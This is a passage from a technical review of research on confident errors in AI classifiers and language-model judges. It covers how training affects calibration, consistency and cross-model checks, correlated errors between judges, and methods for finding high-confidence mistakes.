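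Their cleanest test varied only the amount of DPO. Between the first and eighth passes through the training data, Mistral-7B's confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 (48%), while its total errors rose by about 7%.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* adds that most benchmarks score answers the same way.

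This kind of reward also favors giving the same answer every time. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one 60% likely to be right and the other 40%. A model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.52, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.60. The second model's repeated answers agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to over 98%. Accuracy also improved, but overconfidence, measured only in the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 31 to 36 points.

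Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) separated the two changes more clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other sets of questions. Accuracy on those sets hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the calibration error of the model's stated confidence rose from 40 to 46 points. Since the model was wrong 46% of the time, it must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every answer. On the training task, calibration error fell from 53 to 37 points, but only because the model made fewer errors. Adding a Brier penalty to the reward cut that error to 3 points with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the original reward was at fault.

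The base model in Damani and colleagues' study was already badly overconfident, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites this result as evidence that overconfidence exists before reinforcement learning. This result and Nakkiran and colleagues' can both hold, because Nakkiran and colleagues counted repeated answers, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number. A base model can vary its answers about as much as it should and still state 95% confidence in each one.

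Not every experiment found that these methods increase overconfidence. Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of the same model on the same data, and calibration error fell from 16.3 points to 13.5 with reinforcement learning, 11.7 with DPO and 3.4 with labels. Reinforcement learning and DPO therefore left most of the miscalibration in place. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the result can't show how the first round affected calibration. The effect may also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but that its confidence in completed answers was the most useful of the methods compared.

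### Unfamiliar variants of a familiar category

A classifier may have to sort a new variety of something it has learned to recognize. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that learns "vehicle" from airplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats. When shown a ship and a deer, it calls both vehicles with equal confidence.

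Su and colleagues trained five types of image classifier and left some subtypes out of the training images. Accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the unfamiliar subtypes in most datasets, and 7 to 13 points lower in photographs of plant and animal species. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On everyday categories, one ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on unfamiliar ones, while its confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

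To check whether any loss of accuracy would have this effect, the researchers blurred or otherwise damaged images of familiar subtypes until the ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unfamiliar ones. Its confidence fell by an average of 17 points on the damaged images and 10 on the unfamiliar subtypes. Even on damaged images, confidence generally fell by less than accuracy, so the difference is one of degree.

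Narrow training seems to be part of the cause. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four, without using more images, the extra calibration error on unfamiliar subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points. Recalibrating on familiar subtypes helped only partly, reducing the ResNet-50's calibration error on unfamiliar subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points for the everyday categories.

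These results resemble those of Wu and Xiao. Confidence gives some warning of error when an input looks strange, as a damaged image or an invented word does, but less when it looks ordinary, like a deer or a redefined word. A judge trained to detect dishonesty on examples of invented facts might likewise miss the phone-plan reply, which misleads by omission. But Su and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that nobody has looked for the same effect in language models.

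### Forced choices and other effects of format

A scorer that can answer only "honest" or "dishonest" has no way to indicate that the payment records are missing. Its output probabilities may reflect some uncertainty, but rescaling can hide it. Suppose "honest" has a probability of 6% and "dishonest" 2%, while the other 92% goes to responses that open with phrases such as "It's unclear". Rescaling the probabilities of the two verdicts to sum to one gives "honest" a confidence of 75%.

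Rescaling isn't necessarily harmful across many verdicts. Xie, Liu and Yao found that it improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones and left calibration error about the same. One model's average AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.75.

The case against forced choices is plausible but largely untested. Wu and Xiao offered no "cannot tell" option, so their results don't show whether the models would have used one. Huang and colleagues came closer to a test when they told LLaMA-3-8B to express uncertainty. Its confident errors fell only from 324 to 306, and it kept only 65% of its correct answers. Letting a model express doubt helps only if it doubts its wrong answers, which it fails to do when an error is stable.

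The order of the questions matters too. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models for their confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt, and overconfidence fell significantly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. A judge that grades its own earlier replies could be overconfident for this reason.

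### Debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on public policy among ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, and a total above 100% shows overconfidence without any reference label. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

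A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence started at 50.0% but climbed to 57.1%.

These controls rule out differences in ability, but they don't show why confidence rises. Each model reported its confidence just after writing a speech for its own side and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so the rise could come from the model's own latest arguments rather than from facing opposition. Comparing the debaters with a model that only read the speeches would help separate these explanations.

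### Comparison with people

People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who, on average, put their chance of winning at 65%, not far below the models' opening figure. But the students' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, and some students expected to lose. The models' estimates were almost uniformly high, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

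The hard-easy effect is people's tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. For instance, someone who always reports 80% confidence is overconfident by 30 points on questions they get right half the time, and underconfident by 15 points on questions they get right 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found that the confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied even less with difficulty than people's does. Such models should be especially overconfident on hard questions, but they won't necessarily be underconfident on easy ones. A model that always reports 98% is underconfident only where its accuracy is above 98%. A model with more moderate confidence can, like people, be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a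 model trained with the Brier penalty that was underconfident on an easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on two harder ones.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to answer as different people, such as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. Prompting a judge to grade as an expert may therefore make it more confident without improving its verdicts.

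## Can confident errors be found without reference labels?

Some confident errors can be found without reference labels by looking for disagreement between the scorer's repeated answers, between the scorer and a second model, or between a verdict and a rule that every correct verdict must satisfy. If two answers to the same question conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness, because a scorer can make the same error every time and other models can share it.

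### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to repeat the question, as described earlier, and treat low agreement among the answers as a warning. This catches errors that come from guessing but misses errors the model makes every time, including many caused by missing definitions.

Ding analyzed 265,000 answers to see how often a model's repeated answers to a question largely agree but are wrong. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people had models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family answer each of their assigned questions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

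On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for mini. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For mini, 36% of the answers it repeated that often were wrong.

Agreement still rose with correctness for every model and question set, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where chance agreement is much rarer. A rule that stopped asking once a consensus formed used 60% fewer answers with no change in the error rate.

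Many of the confident errors persisted across prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. The participants wrote their own prompts, so rewording the question would probably not have exposed these errors. In a few cases, the answer key may be wrong instead.

The participants did not record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with versions dated April 2025. The average agreement was again 89% and 82%, and both models were right on 48% of questions. These models are old, and the study did not cover OpenAI's reasoning models. In an exploratory check on three later models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, at 94%, but was right less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%). Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's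 were wrong. The check used the same number of questions but only ten answers to each, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

This check may find fewer errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

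Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. This drop is almost guaranteed by definition, since errors chosen for their lack of variation can't vary more than correct answers do. The results of a different method, asking each model whether its own answer was true, are more informative. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.67–0.85 for errors that varied to 0.53–0.75 for self-consistent ones.

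### Reading an answer through a second model

A second model may know something the first one doesn't. Tan and colleagues use this idea in their cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The first model answers a question. A second model, the verifier, then processes the question and the answer without writing anything. One probe reads the first model's activations and another reads the verifier's, and each returns an error score. The final score is

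score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose on held-out examples.

They tested this on answers from four models to two sets of trivia and science questions. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

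A good part of this gain may come from using a larger model rather than a different one. For one set of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the AUROC was 0.87 and the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. Two verifiers smaller than the original model raised the AUROC only to 0.84 and 0.85.

The cross-model probe still needs labels, because its training uses answers marked right or wrong, but the user doesn't have to label each new answer.

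Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose two measures that need no training. In their example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the right year is 1941. A verifier reads the question and the answer in a single pass. The evaluator notes the probability p that the verifier gives to each token of the answer and computes

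cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the answer is a single token and the verifier gives it a probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. At 2%, it is 50, which suggests an error.

The second measure, cross-model entropy, ignores which token the answer contains. It measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over all possible tokens q at each position:

cross-model entropy = average over positions of −Σ p(q) ln p(q)

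Perplexity is high when the verifier expected a different answer, and entropy is high when it had no clear expectation.

Gorbett and Jana compared both measures with the entropy of the model that wrote the answer. They also had the verifier write its own answer and checked whether the two answers matched. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was more accurate by over five percentage points.

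| Questions | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with a source passage | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, without a passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Cross-model perplexity was clearly better than the first model's own entropy only on multiple-choice questions. On trivia without a passage, neither new measure beat that entropy. Comparing answers worked best on all four sets, although it takes more compute because the verifier has to generate text. Its 0.90 on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks because the best verifier there solved 90% of the problems, so its answers were close to an answer key. A user who could run that verifier might skip the weaker model.

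The measures fail when the verifier and the first model have the same gaps in knowledge. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally accurate on trivia questions that came with a passage. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the AUROCs cover every error, including those the first model made with low confidence.

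When a model is used as a judge, cross-model perplexity measures little more than how strongly a second model agrees with its verdict. If the verdict is the single token "honest", the perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the second model gives to "honest". The measure exposes fewer of the first judge's confident errors the more often the second judge makes them too.

### Judges that repeat each other's errors

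The best evidence on this question comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They gave the decision model Jev and three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) the same grading criteria for essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated. Most criteria had a few ordered levels, such as grades from 1 to 5. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had judged the same items.

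Of the 252 language-model verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the shop had used all three models to check Jev and reviewed every disagreement, it would have found at most ten of the 84 errors.

A language model would repeat some of Jev's errors by coincidence. Suppose it gives a 3 to half of the essays that people graded 4. If Jev wrongly gives such an essay a 3, the language model has a 50% chance of doing the same, even if nothing about that essay misled both. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated this chance for each error from the language model's verdicts on other items with the same criterion and human label. If the errors were independent, the language model would have repeated 50.3% of Jev's errors.

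They ran the same test with Decider, Perplexity's decision model. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did only slightly better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

Some of these errors are debatable. Where several people rated each item, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the judges may have shared a reasonable minority view. The judges may also have learned from similar data. Decider's developers used a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of its training examples but don't disclose how many. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

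Language models from different companies also repeat each other's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

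independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges, the result is 2.18. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts may be more accurate on ordinary material.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

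### Does a model from another company help?

Choosing a second judge from another company seems like an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

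share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. They will both accept the same 8.8% of false claims. Choosing a less similar model might lower the correlation to 0.2, which would reduce that share to 7.2%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.3 would reduce it to 3.7%, so improving accuracy helps more in this example than choosing a less similar model.

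Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to read the judgments of 15 open models, and their results fit this arithmetic. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how well it will check another model.

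### Why 9.6% in one study and 96% in another?

Tan and colleagues built their probe on the much more hopeful finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This seems to contradict the 96.0% for Jev, since both figures measure how often one model repeats another's confident errors. Several differences between the tests help explain the gap.

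The number of possible answers probably matters most. The Qwen and Llama models answered in their own words, so two models that were both wrong would rarely give the same answer by chance. Jev and the language models chose from a few levels, and chance alone would have produced about half of the matches. The 9.6% may therefore be further above chance, in relative terms, than the 96.0%.

A second judge is least useful for finding errors when there are only two possible verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong must agree. With more options, they can give different wrong verdicts, and the disagreement shows the user that at least one is wrong. In Kohli's test, which had three possible verdicts, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They gave the same wrong verdict on 29 of these, so comparing verdicts would have flagged the other 22.

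Even when a question has several wrong options, models that miss it often choose the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. These figures count only questions that the compared models got wrong, so they can't be compared directly with the 9.6% or the 96.0%, which also include cases where the second model was right.

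Models can all fail on the same question even when they aren't choosing from a list of options. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the options from GPQA questions and found that all the models in the pool were wrong on the same 12.7% of them. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2%. Comparing the models' answers can't identify the right answer in such cases, but it could still reveal a problem if the wrong answers differ.

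The two studies also counted repetition differently. Qwen's errors counted as shared only if Llama gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so an error that Llama made in 14 of 15 samples would not have counted toward the 9.6%. Jev's errors counted as repeated if a language model gave the same verdict once.

The second model's relative accuracy also matters. Llama-3.1-70B was five times the size of Qwen, the model it checked, and probably knew many answers that Qwen didn't. The language models checking Jev had no such advantage, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from Jev's in 19 of 27 comparisons. They were also newer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong, so the overlap in models' errors may have grown since Tan and colleagues' test.

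Finally, trivia questions usually have settled answers, while the raters disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors. If judges all apply the same standard to an essay, and it differs from the raters' standard, they will all make the same "error".

The shop's scorer chooses between two verdicts on questions people sometimes disagree about, so it is closer to Jev's case. The overlap might still be well below 96%. On HealthBench, where judges decide whether a medical reply meets a criterion, the language models repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. The shop might also do better by asking both models an open question, such as when the refund was paid, and comparing their answers instead of their verdicts. None of these studies tested open questions on judges.

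### Looking for contradictions

Some checks don't depend on another model's opinion. If a judge picks the better of two replies, showing them again in reverse order tests whether its choice stays the same. Yu and colleagues used this check to find many confident errors by relevance judges.

Changing the order of the answer options also makes repeated sampling more informative. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with about 25% for a model with no preference. If the order never changes, a model with such a preference may keep choosing the same letter because of its position, which looks like confidence.

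A scorer that judges one reply at a time has no order to reverse, but the shop can ask it in separate requests whether the refund reply is accurate and whether the reply is inaccurate. If both outputs are yes, one of them is wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues extend this test to two models. One of their pairs consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and this can be established without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the test proves that they share at least six errors. The test misses the other four if both models reject the true claim, because their answers are then consistent.

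In their experiments, the test certified 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' written verdicts shared, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The researchers also prove that unlabeled verdicts can't be used to determine how many consistent errors remain. If the true and false claims in a pair traded places, a shared error would become a shared correct answer, but the verdicts would be the same.

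The test also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. "The refund went out on Monday" and "The refund did not go out on Monday" meet this condition. "The reply about phone plans is honest" and "The reply about phone plans is misleading" may not meet it, since a reply can be literally true and still misleading.

When two models agree and neither contradicts itself, the shop could still review the verdicts where the lower of the two models' confidence scores is smallest. Gorbett and colleagues tried this with probes trained on labeled claims. Among the 10% of accepted claims with the lowest scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. This method finds shared errors when at least one model has low confidence, but it puts errors that both models make confidently last in line for review.

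### Rules that a correct output must satisfy

Programmers have long used assertions, statements that must be true if a program is working properly. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to machine learning. A model assertion is a short piece of code that checks a model's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when they break a rule.

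One of their rules checked a model that finds vehicles in video. A car that appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and returns in the one after has probably been there all along, so the rule raised an alarm. Another raised an alarm when three vehicles overlapped in a way that real vehicles can't. A third checked a model that classifies heart rhythms. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, so a classification that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds is suspect.

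Kang and colleagues manually checked 50 alarms from each of six rules. Depending on the rule, 88% to 100% of the alarms pointed to a real model error. The rules also caught confident errors, including some in the vehicle video with higher confidence than about 94% of the model's detections. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code.

The high share of correct alarms doesn't show how many errors the rules missed. A model that mistakes a truck for a car in every frame would never trigger the rule about vanishing vehicles. Someone also has to think of each rule, usually after seeing the model make that kind of mistake.

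One rule would have been enough to catch the shop's false refund verdict. If a reply says a payment has gone out and the ledger shows none, the scorer should not call the reply honest. The shop would need software to recognize such statements in customers' conversations, and that software could make mistakes. But because the rule checks the verdict against a payment record instead of another model's opinion, it would flag the verdict even if every available judge had called the reply honest at 95% confidence. The shop could not write a similar rule for the phone-plan reply, which no record can settle.

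## Which verdicts should people check to find errors the scorer does not suspect?

To find errors that a low confidence score doesn't flag, people have to check verdicts the scorer gave with high confidence. The shop's staff review only verdicts below 90% confidence, and there are too many others to check them all. Checking a random sample of the others shows whether there is a problem. If the errors occur in groups, checking verdicts similar to the errors already found can reveal far more of them for the same number of labels.

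### Uncertainty sampling

When people can label only a few items, the usual method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items with the lowest confidence. It comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to train better models with fewer labels. An item near the boundary between two verdicts is more useful for training than one the model already classifies correctly at 99% confidence.

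Uncertainty sampling finds many errors, but confident errors are among the last it finds because people label the least confident verdicts first. In the shop's audit of 200 verdicts, 35 of the 90 verdicts with confidence below 0.8 were wrong (39%), compared with 10 of the 50 at 0.9 or above (20%). If the shop had labeled only the 90 least confident verdicts, it would have found more than half of the 63 errors but none of the 10 made with confidence of 0.9 or above.

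Labels chosen this way also don't measure the accuracy of the confident verdicts. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the range of possible accuracies when only some verdicts are labeled. The lower bound counts all the unlabeled verdicts as wrong, and the upper bound counts them all as right. Of the 90 least confident verdicts, 55 were correct, so the accuracy of all 200 could be anywhere from 27.5% to 82.5%.

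### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls errors made at low confidence "known unknowns" and errors made at high confidence "unknown unknowns". Users can see from the low confidence that a verdict may be an error of the first kind, but they get no such warning of the second.

Unknown unknowns are harder to find when they involve rare cases. One example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of all pages. Suppose it is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page the classifier had missed, and about 1,000 of the pages they read would be harmless ones it had wrongly flagged.

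The researchers therefore paid people to look for pages that would fool the classifier. In the first version of the game, players earned a cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted human judges decided which pages those were, but this could take a few hours, so the researchers began to show players the classifier's verdict immediately. Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, and some cheated by insisting that every verdict was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid more for errors the classifier had made with higher confidence.

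More than 25% of the pages submitted to the adult-content game exposed an error, compared with 16% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence.

These percentages overstate how well the game works, because players saw the verdict before submitting a page and could drop the ones the classifier got right. They also leave out the time players spent searching. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the game, since most errors in the random sample were near misses. The players' finds also weren't just oddities, because a new classifier trained on some of them could sort others correctly.

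Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a similar public challenge, which asked people for images that models would confidently misclassify. Such a challenge can uncover failures that haven't yet occurred in a company's own data, but it can't measure how common they are because the participants choose the cases.

### Searching group by group

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed an algorithm that searches a model's past verdicts for confident errors. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color alone separates the two animals in these pictures, so the classifier may call a white dog a cat with high confidence. It will probably make the same mistake with other white dogs, so someone who finds one such error knows where to look for more.

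The search first keeps only the items that the model assigned to one chosen category, such as "cat", with confidence above a cutoff. For the shop, these would be the replies its scorer labeled honest with confidence above the cutoff.

The algorithm then divides the remaining items into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A short description, such as "mentions a refund and has fewer than 50 words", defines each group. The algorithm builds the groups one at a time, each time choosing the description that covers the most ungrouped items relative to a penalty for dissimilar members and long descriptions.

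Finally, a bandit algorithm decides which group to sample. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine: a gambler facing several machines must divide the money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each group is a machine and each error is a payout. The algorithm checks one item from every group, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

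average reward + √(2 ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The search draws a random unchecked item from that group and asks an "oracle", usually a person, for the right answer. Finding an error earns a reward of 1 minus one-fifth of the labeling cost, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The square-root term adds a bonus for groups that the search has barely explored.

Suppose the shop has made 20 checks, and ignore labeling costs. It found three errors in ten refund replies, none in eight delivery replies and none in two phone-plan replies. Refunds score 1.07, deliveries 0.87 and phone plans 1.73, so the algorithm checks a phone-plan reply next, even though every known error concerns refunds. If four more phone-plan checks find no errors, the algorithm returns to refunds.

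The search also uses up the unchecked items in each group, so the algorithm gives less weight to a group's older results as fewer of these items remain. A result from when a group had 40 unchecked items counts half as much once it has 20.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four sets of data in which the training examples differed from the test examples.

| Material | Items | Difference between training and test |
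|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences, positive or negative | 10,000 | Training omitted some kinds of negative sentence |
| Sentences about movies, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Training omitted some kinds of sentence |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 50,000 | Training used electronics reviews, the test used book reviews |
| Pictures of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Training used only black dogs and cats that weren't black |

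The grouping concentrated the errors. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they were spread across the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. Among the pictures, the search repeatedly selected white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

The researchers compared the whole method with random checks, checks of the least confident items above the cutoff, and checks of the items least like the training data. Their method had the lowest regret, the reward a search loses by not always choosing the best group, on all four datasets. Their bandit also beat other bandit algorithms on three of the datasets, but an existing algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

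This supports searching by group when errors are clustered, but the test favored the method. In three of the four sets, the researchers had created the clusters by removing particular kinds of example from the training data. The confidence cutoff was only 0.65, so many of the errors would not count as confident at 0.9. The labeling budget was also generous, at 20% of the items above the cutoff, or 2,000 labels for 10,000 accepted verdicts.

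The method also depends on having features that describe the failures. If the shop groups replies only by topic and length, it can't isolate errors caused by an unusual term in the refund policy. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, fill such gaps by showing workers rules that describe a classifier's decisions and challenging them to invent counterexamples. A bandit algorithm picks the next rule. On three datasets, their method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than earlier methods.

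### Predicting which confident verdicts are wrong

In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) doubt that a second model is a practical way to pick out confident errors without a search. They studied models that predict from students' online activity whether they will pass a course. In their example, a student spends little time on the videos because the material is too hard. Most earlier students who spent little time on the videos already knew the material and passed, so the model confidently predicts a pass and the instructor doesn't step in.

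The university already had the students' results for all six courses, so the researchers could count confident errors without searching for them. They compared a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with a neural network. The two were often about equally accurate, but the neural network made more confident errors. In one online course with 15,394 students, a rate of only 2% still meant confident errors about more than 300 students.

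Galici and colleagues then tried to explain the errors with a linear regression on 45 measures of behavior and two demographic variables. The regression explained little of the variation, and they concluded that a second model wouldn't detect the errors well. They add that any model able to detect the errors could be used to improve the first model.

The regression is weak evidence for that conclusion. It coded confident correct predictions as 0, uncertain ones as 1 and confident errors as 2, as if these were steps on a scale, and it could detect only linear relationships. The study also showed 112 educators a mock screen with alerts for students whose predictions might be confident errors, and 82% felt better assisted with the alerts. However, producing those alerts would require the kind of detector that the study argues against building.

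Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A3Rank*, test the original model on altered copies of each image. In one example, a classifier was 95% confident that a picture showed a bird, but it labeled only one of four altered copies a bird and two a cat. The ranking score starts from the original confidence, goes up when the model gives copies the same label and goes down when it gives them a different one. This picture's score fell from 0.95 to −1.19, which moved it toward the front of the queue for human checking.

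The researchers used several methods to rank 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, altered to simulate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. They then counted the errors made with over 90% confidence among the first 5,000 pictures on each method's list. A3Rank's list had 270, the best rival's had 119, and that of DeepGini, which ranks by uncertainty, had none. DeepGini did nearly as well as A3Rank when errors at any confidence were counted. It found 4.1 times as many as random selection, and A3Rank found 4.6 times as many.

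DeepGini's result of zero is almost automatic, because the 5,000 least confident pictures don't include the confident ones. A fairer comparison would be a random sample of the pictures above 90% confidence, 5.8% of which were wrong. The published counts imply that A3Rank's first 5,000 contained at most 1,865 such pictures, so at least 14.5% of those were wrong. Checking only those would therefore find at least 2.5 times as many errors as checking the same number of confident pictures at random. On a set with 100 categories, the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of only 4.4%, below the 8.9% among all confident pictures, so it doesn't show that A3Rank beats random checking there.

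Wei and colleagues tested only one small type of image classifier. For a language-model judge, the closest equivalent would be to reword the question or reverse the order of the replies. This would miss errors that persist through rewording, such as many of those Ding found in GPT-4.1.

### Directed search on language-model judges

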